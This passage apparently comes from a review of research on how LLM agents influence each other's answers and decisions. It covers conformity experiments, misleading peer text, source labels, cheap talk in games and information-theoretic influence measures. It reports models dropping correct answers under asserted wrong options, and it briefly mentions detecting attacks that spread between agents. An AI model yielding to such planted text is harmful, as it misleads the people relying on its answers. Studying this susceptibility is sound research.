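*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents change their answers when they merely think again. Five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, without seeing one another's answers. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate runs, starting each time from its own first answer.

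| What the agent saw before answering again | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Only its own first answer | 37.0% |
| The other four agents' answers as well | 46.9% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

About half of the answers changed after a full exchange, but more than a third changed with no partner, so attributing every change to the partners would overstate their influence.

Seeing the other answers raised the rate of change by a net 10 percentage points. In 1,094 of the 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer only when it saw the others' answers, and in 581 it did so only when it reconsidered alone. Some of these differences are chance, but seeing partners' answers can also keep an agent from changing its own. With another model, Qwen3-Plus, 74.1% of answers changed when the agents reconsidered alone and 47.8% when they saw the others' answers.

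Hao and colleagues use "strict conformity" only for agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone but switched to another agent's answer when they saw it. Of the GPT-4o agents that kept their answer alone, 29.3% strictly conformed. Only 39.4% of all the changes made after agents saw the others' answers met this definition.

These labels are somewhat uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only once. When they asked GPT-4o each question from another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, three times, 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question disagreed. An agent that kept its answer in one run without a partner might have changed it in another. Chance changes don't bias the 10-point difference, because they affect both conditions and cancel out on average.

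The wording of the request also affects how often an agent changes its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt asked it to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. If the software that connects the agents adds "please reconsider" to every round, the matched control needs the same phrase. If the partner wrote the phrase, it is part of the message under study.

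A change of mind may also be an improvement. Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 went from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found a less favourable balance in four small open models that read the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were split. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their errors, compared with 32.7% when the peers were split. The peers gave no reasons, and questions a model has already got wrong are probably harder, which may explain why correction was weaker.

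### A suggested answer with no speaker

Reconsideration explains only some of these changes. Text that suggests an answer can cause many more, even when it isn't attributed to anyone. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave 2,500 questions to six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After a model answered, they inserted six lines of text and asked again. In the main conditions, all six lines asserted whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

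| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting the wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Similar lines in a conversational tone from six named people | 66.8% |
| The same lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

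Hu and Qu call the 66.5% the speaker-free floor. It hardly changed when they paraphrased the six lines (65.9%), so exact repetition doesn't explain it. They also checked two of the models with the answer options hidden, letting them reply in their own words. The floor was then 75.4%, but these models abandoned about 49% of their correct answers when just asked again, so the assertion itself added 26.5 points, much less than in the multiple-choice version.

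Attributing the lines to a person didn't reliably increase their effect. Lines from numbered people had less effect than lines with no speaker in four of the six models, and more in the other two. Whether the text looked like evidence mattered more. A separate test on two models kept the same six lines and changed only a short phrase describing their source. The models abandoned between 85% and 99% of their correct answers when the phrase attributed the lines to a person, a database, an expert, a retrieved reference or no particular source. They abandoned 52% when it called the lines an unrelated random string.

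One objection is that the model may still infer a speaker. The lines arrive in the user's prompt, and a model trained to help users may read them as the user's own view. Hu and Qu tried to rule this out by placing the wrong answer in a corrupted log, and the rate was still 67.7%. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since the user still chose to show the model the log.

Qu and colleagues had run nearly the opposite control, in which peers spoke but gave no answer. The models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure, compared with 34.9% when three peers gave the right answer and three gave wrong ones. The 25.3% includes any answers the models would have changed on their own.

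Subtracting the speaker-free floor from a message's effect helps show whether it mattered who was speaking, but it would hide most of the influence when the question is whether the message mattered. Suppose an unsigned note about X's missed deliveries moved the buyer as much as the partner's warning does. The buyer would then not be deferring to its partner, but the partner would still have caused the order, because without the partner the buyer would have read neither the note nor the warning.

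### How early the answer changes

An agent usually writes some reasoning between reading a message and giving its decision. Batra and colleagues tested whether the decision depends on that reasoning. They assembled 2,400 questions, 800 each on knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety and refusal. Three copies of a model debated each question over several rounds. In the matched control, called reflection, the copies worked alone.

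The researchers took the responses from both conditions where an agent had changed its answer. They deleted the reasoning the agent had written in that round and made the agent answer immediately. If the forced answer matched the new answer, the agent could already give that answer before writing any reasoning about it.

| Model | Forced answer matches, debate | Forced answer matches, reflection |
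|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

The models changed their answers on different questions in the two conditions, which could have distorted the comparison. On questions where answers changed in both conditions, the differences were similar to the overall ones, at 41 points for Qwen, 16 for Llama and 36 for Gemma.

On Qwen, Batra and colleagues also replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. Neutral filler of the same length left the gap in match rate between debate and reflection intact (62.9% against 15.6%). Reasoning that the model had written about a different question almost closed it (52.6% against 48.0%). They conclude that unrelated reasoning removes the effect, but the gap narrowed mostly because the match rate in reflection more than doubled. An agent forced to answer at once may tend to repeat its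 old answer, and unrelated reasoning may weaken this tendency. If so, the control is weak evidence about the partner's influence.

When forced to answer, agents that had kept their answer gave the same one in 97% to 99% of cases. This suggests that few of them leaned towards a partner's answer at first and then reasoned their way back. But this isn't a strong test, because the sample probably includes many agents whose partners already agreed with them.

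For the supplier case, these results suggest that the buyer has often made its choice before it writes out its reasoning. If the warning has already determined the choice, a paragraph weighing price against reliability may only justify it. But about a third of Qwen's changes, and about half of the other two models' changes, did not appear in the forced answer, so the written reasoning may still matter in many cases.

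### The partner's answer and its reasons

Batra and colleagues also separated the partners' final answers from their reasoning. They took first-round cases in which at least one partner disagreed with the receiver, and showed the receiver either only the partners' final-answer lines or only their reasoning with those lines removed. They measured the log-odds of the partner's answer against the receiver's previous one.

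On Qwen, the answers alone raised the log-odds by 0.59 (multiplying the odds by 1.8), the reasoning alone by 1.31 (a factor of 3.7), and the full messages by 1.95 (a factor of 7, the same as the invented warning about supplier X). The researchers attribute 69% of the influence on Qwen to reasoning, and 60% on Gemma. They calculate this share by dividing the effect of the reasoning alone by the sum of the two separate effects.

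These shares should be read with caution, because the two effects don't always add up to the total. They nearly do on Qwen, but they fall short by 0.69 on Llama and exceed the total by 0.43 on Gemma. A partner's reasoning also tends to reveal its answer. If the reasoning works through a sum and arrives at 14, a reader can still see the answer after the line "final answer: 14" is deleted. Some of the influence that the researchers attribute to reasoning may therefore come from the answer.

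Reasoning made less difference in the experiment with five GPT-4o agents, where it raised the rate at which agents changed their answers by only 4 points. But those agents had already seen the others' answers, so the reasoning could only add to the effect of seeing them. Counting changed answers also misses shifts in probability too small to change the choice.

To find out whether any reasons will do, Hao and colleagues had a single partner support the same wrong answer in four ways. They used 500 cases, drawn from 100 questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and told the receiver that its own earlier answer had been the correct one. (This was true in about half of the cases.)

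| What the partner wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that doesn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The percentages are how often the receiver adopted the wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it more often after generic text than after a bare claim, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it less often. All three models adopted it most often after a specific argument. The specific argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, so length may explain part of the difference. The rates are higher than in ordinary debate because the researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o was likely to change its answer.

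### Who seems to have written it

The effect of a message depends partly on whose response the prompt says it is. In the debate prompts, one slot holds the receiver's own previous response and the others hold its partners' responses. Batra and colleagues swapped the texts in two slots, so that the prompt presented a partner's response as the receiver's own and the receiver's response as the partner's. The log-odds moved towards whichever text was in the receiver's own slot, by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving that slot to another place in the prompt changed them by 0.03 or less, so the effect comes from the label, not the position.

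The receiver may trust its own work more, or it may be trying to stay consistent with what it seems to have said before. The swap can't distinguish between these explanations. Its result is consistent with the experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, in which models corrected a wrong claim more often when it seemed to come from someone else.

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, looked for the same preference in many more models and found a small one. Across 40 model versions, an answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model. In a test of whether models correct wrong answers, all 34 versions corrected every one regardless of the label, so the questions were too easy to reveal a difference. A label may well matter more when the receiver is unsure.

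What the prompt says about the partner also matters. Batra and colleagues described the partner as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The effects, in log-odds, were:

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person to professor | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Poor record to strong record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
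| No description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Track record had the larger effect in every model. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it contrasts a strong record with a poor one but a professor only with an ordinary person. Still, telling the buyer that its partner's previous warnings were accurate would probably do more than giving the partner a senior job title. Hu and Qu found that the bare label "Expert" did little. On questions where the model had been less than 90% confident, the label added 1.9 points to the speaker-free floor, and introducing the speakers as a panel of expert professors added another 8.8.

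A receiver can also treat a partner's identity as a sign of what the partner knows. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses prompts that separate the two. In one task, a group votes on which fruit to display in a room, and the receiver is told either that the other agents have inspected the room or that they haven't seen it. Other prompts vary whether the agents will keep working together. If agents that know nothing about the room still sway the receiver, their knowledge of the room can't be the reason.

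### Messages in repeated games

In the studies so far, the receiver has been answering a question. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied agents whose choices affect each other's scores. Cheap talk is an economist's term for messages that don't directly affect anyone's score and don't commit anyone to a choice. Two copies of a model played a ten-round game, each choosing A or B in every round. In half of the games, both agents sent a short sentence before choosing.

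The researchers planned 19,200 games with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, four sets of payoffs and six cover stories, such as business or friendship. One set of payoffs was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player scores more by choosing B, but both score more if they both choose A than if they both choose B. The main outcome was how often an agent switched its action from one round to the next.

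Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. Most of this drop came from Qwen 2.5 and Granite, which switched in more than 90% of rounds without messages. Their rates fell by 83 and 74 percentage points, compared with 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. In 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, messages significantly increased switching. With messages, the agents also chose A about 18 to 23 percentage points more often and earned higher scores, though the lower switching rate alone doesn't show which action they settled on.

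The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the partner's message. Agents in the message condition also wrote messages, and they had longer instructions, which told them to critically evaluate what they received. The researchers never swapped the letters A and B or the order of the options. The constant alternation could therefore reflect a habit of not repeating the last letter, and any text between choices might interrupt it.

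To separate these possibilities, Lorè and colleagues took 38,400 decisions from games with messages. They kept the earlier history as it was, placed one of seven versions of the current message before each decision, and read off the model's probability of choosing A. If this probability is p in one round and q in the next, the chance that two independent choices differ is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

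The first term on the right is large when the agent's preference moves between rounds, and the other two are large when the agent is nearly undecided within a round. The table gives the percentage-point reduction in expected switching compared with no current message. The unrelated text was a few lines such as "The sky is blue. Grass is green."

| Text before the decision | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
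|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The receiver's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| The partner's message, shown as the receiver's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| The receiver's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
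| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen's switching depended much more on who seemed to have written the message than on who had actually written it, which hardly mattered. The partner's words reduced switching by 12.9 points when they appeared under the partner's name and by 4.4 points when they appeared under the receiver's. In the debates, by contrast, a text had more influence when the receiver took it for its own. The task may explain the difference, because in a game a partner's message is a clue to what the partner will do next, while the same sentence from the receiver is not.

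The size of Qwen's message effect depends heavily on the reference message. The effect is 12.9 points compared with no message, 5.5 compared with plain unrelated text, and 21.1 compared with unrelated text under the partner's name. The last figure is so large partly because that reference itself increased expected switching, as it did in all four models. Unrelated text may not be a neutral reference when it appears under the partner's name, since a remark about the colour of grass is strange in the middle of a negotiation.

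The formula also separates two effects of the message. For Qwen, 8.7 of the 12.9 points came from less indecision within rounds and 4.2 from a steadier preference between rounds. With plain unrelated text, the same two effects were 6.4 and 1.0 points. Almost any text made Qwen more decisive, but the steadiness of its preference depended more on what the partner wrote.

Deleting the latest message had almost no effect on Granite's switching, although switching had fallen by 74 points over whole games with messages. The first result is a fixed-history effect, while the second is a regenerated effect that may also reflect different instructions in the two sets of games. The two figures aren't on quite the same scale, and the replayed histories came from games in which switching was already rare. Even so, most of Granite's change probably came from earlier messages, its own messages or the different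 instructions.

In another experiment on the same decisions, the researchers varied both the message and the partner's last action. In the message, the partner said either that it would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or that it would put its own score first. The prompt listed the partner's last action as either A or B, and the receiver's as A. The table shows how much expected switching rose, in percentage points, when the message was selfish instead of cooperative.

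| Partner's last action | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.2 | +39.8 | +11.9 | +19.9 |
| B | −3.6 | −0.8 | −24.3 | −12.7 |

In three of the models, the same change of message clearly had opposite effects after the two actions, or had an effect after only one of them. For Granite, the message had a large effect in each history, but averaging over both would give an effect of less than 4 points. Fresh and Shin's warning that a message's effect depends on what came before it therefore applies to agents too.

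### Choosing a control

For the buying agent, the experiments suggest these comparisons:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Did the message matter, beyond a second chance to think? | The warning against an extra turn with no message |
| Did its content matter? | The warning against an ordinary remark from the partner |
| Did it matter that anyone said it? | The warning against the same words with no speaker |
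| Did the apparent author matter? | The warning under the partner's name or as the buyer's own note |
| Did the reasons matter? | "Choose Y" against "Choose Y, because X missed two deliveries" |
| Did the partner's reputation matter? | The same warning with a good or bad record of past warnings |

Even if a researcher runs all of these, there may be no unique way to divide the 45-point effect among them. Suppose the buyer chooses Y in 25% of runs after an unsigned neutral line and in 60% after an unsigned warning. With the partner's name attached, the figures are 20% and 70%. The warning's content adds 35 points without the name and 50 with it, while the name lowers the rate by 5 points for the neutral line and raises it by 10 for the warning. A researcher needs all four versions to see this. Lorè and colleagues tested unrelated text with and without the partner's name, but they never showed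 the partner's real message without any name, so we can't tell from their results how much effect it would have had as unsigned text.

The percentages are unlikely to carry over to the agents that companies use now. Most come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is also far behind current systems. Even among the three larger models that Hao and colleagues tested, the share of answers that changed without a partner ranged from 12% to 74%. Measuring how a particular buyer responds to its partner therefore requires running the controls on that buyer.

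The decisions were also very simple. A choice between lettered options lets researchers read exact probabilities, but a real buyer could ask for delivery records, split the order or wait a week. A warning might have more effect on whether the buyer investigates X than on which supplier it picks, and none of the multiple-choice experiments would detect that. The receivers also couldn't look anything up to check a partner's claims.

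Satla and Nagaraj tested advice in a navigation task, where a model has to choose a series of moves to reach the highest reward. On their first two maps, models reached the goal in 78.8% of runs with helpful advice and 3.8% with misleading advice. These maps had no runs without advice, so we can't tell how much of this gap came from help and how much from harm. The researchers therefore tested 96 more maps with and without advice. Misleading advice lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points for Command A and 13.5 for GPT-4.1-mini, even though both models could see the full map and all the rewards, and so could have checked the route themselves.

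## Can influence be estimated from action probabilities or conversation logs?

Rerunning conversations takes a lot of computation and requires a saved copy of everything the receiver could see. Estimating influence from the receiver's action probabilities or from logs often takes less computation. The best-known estimates predate agents built on language models and come from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards.

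### Signalling and listening

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of small neural networks to play simple games. Before each move, the agents could send each other a symbol with no fixed meaning. The payoffs changed every round, so an agent could benefit from knowing the other's next move.

The researchers distinguish two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages carry information about what it sees or does, and positive listening means that the messages change what the receiver does. They measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

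Changing the message hardly affected the receiver, even though the agents' signalling score of 0.20 in games with two actions suggested that they were announcing their moves. In 89% of test games with two actions, and 99.9% of those with eight, the measured influence was within 2% of its value when messages have no effect. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery. The signalling score was still 0.20, although these messages could not help any agent.

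This happened because the same layers produced both the action and the message, and those layers grouped situations by the action the agent was about to take. The messages therefore reflected the action, even when the researchers left the message output untrained. When they used a separate network for messages, the score fell to 0.03.

A language model also uses the same network to write its messages and choose its actions. If the partner states a preference for Y and later approves an order from Y, the transcript shows signalling but gives no evidence that the message influenced the buyer.

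### From a measure to a reward

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, the mutual information between the sender's message and the receiver's action in a given situation. With h for everything that has happened so far, m for a message and a for an action, it is

CIC = Σₘ P(m | h) Σₐ P(a | h, m) log₂ [P(a | h, m) / P(a | h)]

P(a | h) is the receiver's average probability of taking action a, weighted by how often the sender would send each message. The inner sum is the KL divergence between the receiver's action distribution after one message and its average action distribution. The measure uses intervention, because the researcher sets each message in turn and records the receiver's action probabilities.

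The calculation has to stay within one situation. Lowe and colleagues show that a simpler measure, which counts how often a message and an action occur together over many games, can miss influence. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always picks the best reply. If the payoffs are random in each game, the two actions are equally often the best reply to a given announcement. The simpler measure is then zero, although the receiver relies on every message.

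Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used nearly the same quantity to train agents. Their influence reward for a message is the inner sum above, so an agent gets a larger reward when its message moves another agent's probabilities further from their average. The average of this reward over the sender's messages equals the CIC.

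The reward improved the agents' joint scores in two games about sharing a limited supply of apples. Influence exceeded an agent's own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, so an average over a long conversation can hide a few decisive messages. Agents that responded more to messages also tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 in the two games. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages were useful, but they point out that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would have lost its influence. Agents that meet only once would not have this protection against lying.

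In one version, the agents had no access to each other's networks, so each learned to predict the others' actions from past behaviour and used the predictions to estimate its own influence. An analyst working from a log does much the same, and in both cases a poor predictor gives a poor estimate.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the measure from the latest message to all earlier ones. They compare the receiver's decision given everything it has seen with its decision given the same history minus the messages:

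multi-step CIC = KL( P(a | history with messages) ‖ P(a | history without messages) )

They estimated the second distribution by feeding the network zeros in place of messages and training it to predict the receiver's usual choices. They then rewarded receivers for responding to messages, using a slightly different distance that made training more stable. The reward was meant only to get the agents to start using the channel. They did not expect it to produce good communication directly, since most ways of responding to a message are unhelpful.

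All three papers are now mostly of historical interest, because their agents invented codes from scratch, while agents built on language models start with a shared language. Reinforcement learning researchers still use the idea, though. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), for example, uses mutual information to measure how messages affect behaviour when some messages arrive damaged.

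### Why a partner that always warns scores zero

In the supplier example, the buyer chooses Y in 70% of runs with the warning and 25% without it. The CIC also depends on how often the partner sends the warning.

| How often the partner warns | Effect of the warning | CIC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 45 points | 0.15 bits |
| 95% of the time | 45 points | 0.03 bits |
| Always | 45 points | 0 |

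The CIC, like a comparison with fresh samples from the partner, shrinks when the partner nearly always sends the same message. If the partner always warns the buyer, the buyer's average decision is the same as its decision after a warning, so the CIC is zero.

The influence reward for a single message depends on how often the partner sends it. When the partner warns 95% of the time, a warning gets a reward of 0.002 bits and silence gets 0.55 bits. Because silence is rare, the buyer's average decision is close to its decision after a warning and farther from its decision after silence.

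This can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose a second partner warns the buyer half the time, and its warnings raise the buyer's chance of choosing Y from 25% to only 45%. Its CIC is 0.032 bits, slightly above the first partner's 0.029 bits when the first partner warns in 95% of cases. A developer who ranked the two by CIC would conclude that the partner with weaker warnings had more influence. That ranking is correct for measuring how much of the variation in orders comes from each partner's choice of message, but wrong for comparing how much effect their warnings have.

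To compare the warnings themselves, a researcher can weight the messages equally for every sender. With two messages at 50% each, the mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first partner then scores 0.15 bits and the second 0.03, regardless of how often each one sends a warning. The message effect in percentage points works just as well here and is easier to read.

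*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence in this way for language models that exchange internal vectors instead of text. Zhang and Emu keep the older names but change the comparisons. For signalling, they test whether a message reveals if the sender's own answer was correct. For listening, they compare the receiver's next-token probabilities with and without the message. For CIC, they compare the sender's message with one the sender produced for a different question. They also measure how each change affects accuracy.

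On a set of school maths problems, messages lowered the accuracy of the model Qwen3-4B by 1 percentage point, the net result of two larger, opposing effects. Messages about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and messages about the right problem recovered 5.2 of those points. On harder problems, messages raised accuracy by 15 points, and messages about a different problem still raised it by 8.3, though this split is rough because it comes from only 60 problems. Large shifts in the receiver's next-token probabilities did not reliably come with large changes in accuracy. A high influence estimate therefore doesn't show that a message helped, or even that it changed the final answer.

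A more direct test of listening is to change the message and see whether the receiver's decision changes to match. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* did this on a synthetic task by replacing the fact that the sender passed on. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%.

### Does the receiver matter more than the sender?

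Researchers with several models can test each one as both the influencing and the influenced agent, then compare how much of the influence each role accounts for. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The models made yes-or-no judgements on three tasks: whether a statement was positive or negative, whether a commonsense claim was true, and whether a remark was sarcastic.

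Each model first labelled every text ten times on its own and explained its choices. The researchers then showed the receiver its own label and explanation alongside an opposing label and explanation from a peer, and asked it to decide again, ten times. The shift is

shift towards a label = P(label after reading the peer) − P(label alone)

If a model calls a remark sarcastic in 2 of 10 runs on its own and in 9 of 10 after a peer argues for sarcasm, the shift is 0.7. When both agents had given both labels, the researchers tested arguments for each label and added the two shifts. The sum cannot exceed 1, because the receiver's starting probabilities for the two labels add up to 1. The researchers counted positive shifts as influence and negative ones as backfiring, in which the receiver moves away from the peer's label.

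In the main comparison, which used the largest model of each family, most influence scores were above 0.5. A receiver's susceptibility is its average score over all its peers, and a sender's persuasiveness is its average score over all its receivers. Susceptibility varied more across models and tasks (standard deviation 0.19) than persuasiveness did (0.10). Gemma 27B was the most susceptible model on every task, at 0.78 to 0.89, even though it almost always gave the same label when it worked alone. A receiver's consistency when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist a partner.

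The study has no matched control, however. The second round added the peer's message along with the receiver's own earlier answer and a request to reconsider. A model that changes its answer whenever it is asked again would look susceptible to every peer. This would inflate the variation between receivers but not between senders, so it could produce part of the 0.19. This is a serious possibility because, in earlier experiments by Hao and colleagues, the share of answers that changed without a partner differed greatly between models. Laustsen and colleagues found almost no changes when the peer agreed with the receiver, but the agreement itself may have stopped the receiver from changing its answer.

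Counting positive and negative shifts separately also keeps chance variation from cancelling out. If a model gives a text each of two labels half the time, the share of runs with a given label differs by nearly 0.2 on average between two sets of ten runs, even without any influence. This matters little for models that nearly always repeat their label, but more for gpt-oss-20b, which gave mixed labels to 58% of the sarcasm texts.

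Susceptibility also depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers changed the prompt for two large models on the sarcasm task, with these influence scores:

| What the receiver saw | Llama 70B reading Qwen 72B | Qwen 72B reading Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents' labels and explanations | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Only the peer's label and explanation | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Both agents' labels, no explanations | 0.45 | 0.53 |

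Qwen appears hard to influence in the first row and easy to influence in the second, and the only difference is whether the software included Qwen's own answer in the context. A developer who wants a less suggestible buyer agent might have more success keeping the agent's earlier reasoning in the context than replacing the model.

The sender's text still mattered. When the researchers swapped the labels and explanations of Llama and gpt-oss-20b between the two roles, both models gave more weight to what gpt-oss had written, regardless of which model appeared to have written it. The results suggest only that the receiver accounted for more of the variation than the sender did among these models and prompts. Including a much more persuasive sender could change that result.

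*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses another baseline, the model's behaviour in conversation with a copy of itself. It measures a new partner's influence as the model's behaviour with that partner minus its behaviour with the copy. This removes habits that the model shows in any conversation of the same length. But the copy also influences the model, so the result compares two partners and doesn't show the effect of having a partner versus having none.

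### Estimating influence from the words in a log

When the receiver is no longer available, an analyst may have only the transcript. Transfer entropy was designed for this kind of record. It measures how much one participant's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond what the second participant's own past predicts.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, adapt the idea to text as semantic transfer entropy. A separate language model reads the transcript and calculates how probable the receiver's next message was, once with access to the sender's earlier messages and once with attention to them blocked. The estimate is

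STE = average of [log₂ P(reply | all earlier messages) − log₂ P(reply | earlier messages except the sender's)]

divided by the length of the reply in tokens. Blocking attention leaves everyone else's messages in place, including those that responded to the sender. The estimate therefore covers only direct dependence, much like a fixed-history effect.

Goodall and colleagues applied it to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. The persuader's messages improved the prediction of the other person's replies by 1.70 bits per token, compared with only 0.05 in the other direction. But messages that used certain persuasion strategies, such as personal stories, scored lower than others. The researchers explain that a story is self-contained and gives few clues to the wording of the reply, so a low score doesn't mean it was unpersuasive.

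In the supplier case, too, transfer entropy between messages would be a poor guide to influence on the decision. If the partner asks "Did you receive the March invoice?", the buyer will probably write "Yes, I received the March invoice." Transfer entropy is high, but the exchange has nothing to do with choosing Y. A warning that changes the buyer's order may have low transfer entropy because the wording of the next message remains hard to predict.

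Perhaps for this reason, the sender can matter more on this measure and the receiver more on a measure of decisions. Goodall and colleagues also had a model generate 3,000 conversations between speakers with flexible or rigid styles of thinking. Flexible senders had somewhat higher scores (0.51 against 0.45 in mixed pairs), and the receiver's style made no detectable difference on its own. In the experiments by Laustsen and colleagues, the receiver mattered more. The results are compatible because the first study measured how well a message predicts the next words, while the second measured how far it shifts a choice.

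*CASPIAN* (2026) applies a form of transfer entropy to the logs of running agents to detect attacks that spread from one agent to the next. It estimates influence separately for messages, shared memory and tool use. It defines "causal influence" as predictive dependence, given the history. That may be enough to alert people to where they should look, but it does not establish that one agent's message changed another's decision.

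### Fitting weights to opinions

Another approach reduces each message to a number and fits a model of how opinions spread. In the DeGroot model, a classic from the study of social networks, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including its own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the influence of agent j on agent i, and each agent's weights add up to 1. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull towards the agent's first opinion, with sᵢ for how open the agent is to others:

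xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − sᵢ) xᵢ(1)

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five different language models discuss a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds. A classifier scored how positive each message was, and the researchers chose the weights that best predicted the scores. They ran one discussion for each model of influence. In the Friedkin–Johnsen discussion, the prompt also kept each agent's first opinion in view. Some of the fitted weights were:

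| Influence of | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 on DeepSeek V3 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Mistral Large on DeepSeek V3 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V3 on GPT-4o mini | 0.29 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 on GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 0.42 |

For DeepSeek V3, the difference must come from the two discussions, which differed in their prompts and by chance. Its fitted openness was 1, which removes the pull towards its first opinion and makes the second equation identical to the first. He and colleagues warn that the weights depend on the opinions they assigned at the start, and they don't present the weights as general facts about the models.

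The weights are also hard to estimate from a single discussion. Twenty rounds give only 19 steps from which to estimate each agent's five weights. If the agents agree, later rounds add almost no information about the weights, because when every score is 0.6, any weights that sum to 1 predict 0.6. A model can therefore fit the opinions very well even when its weights are nearly arbitrary. The scores also describe what the agents wrote, which may differ from the stance a probe would detect in their activations.

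Fitted weights are more convincing when researchers control the agents' starting opinions and repeat the discussion many times. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family in groups of 24 agents. They gave each model its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja", and filled its agents' memories with it. At each step, one random agent said a label and another added it to its memory, until the group agreed. In all seven families, the largest or most capable model's label won most often. In groups with only two models, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

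The researchers fitted a single strength to each model, and it rose with size in the three families they analysed. The strengths for Gemma 4 were 2.52, 3.19 and 3.44. A strong model outputs the majority label in its memory more often than that label's share of the memory, so other agents' labels change its output less. It may win mainly by keeping its label for longer. Laustsen and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger senders when models of different sizes had a single exchange. Both findings could be true, because a small resistance to each message can add up over hundreds of messages.

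### Exposure and realised influence

In the discussion about Noah, every agent saw every other agent's messages, but the fitted weights were far from equal. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* draws this distinction between an exposure graph and a realised-influence graph.

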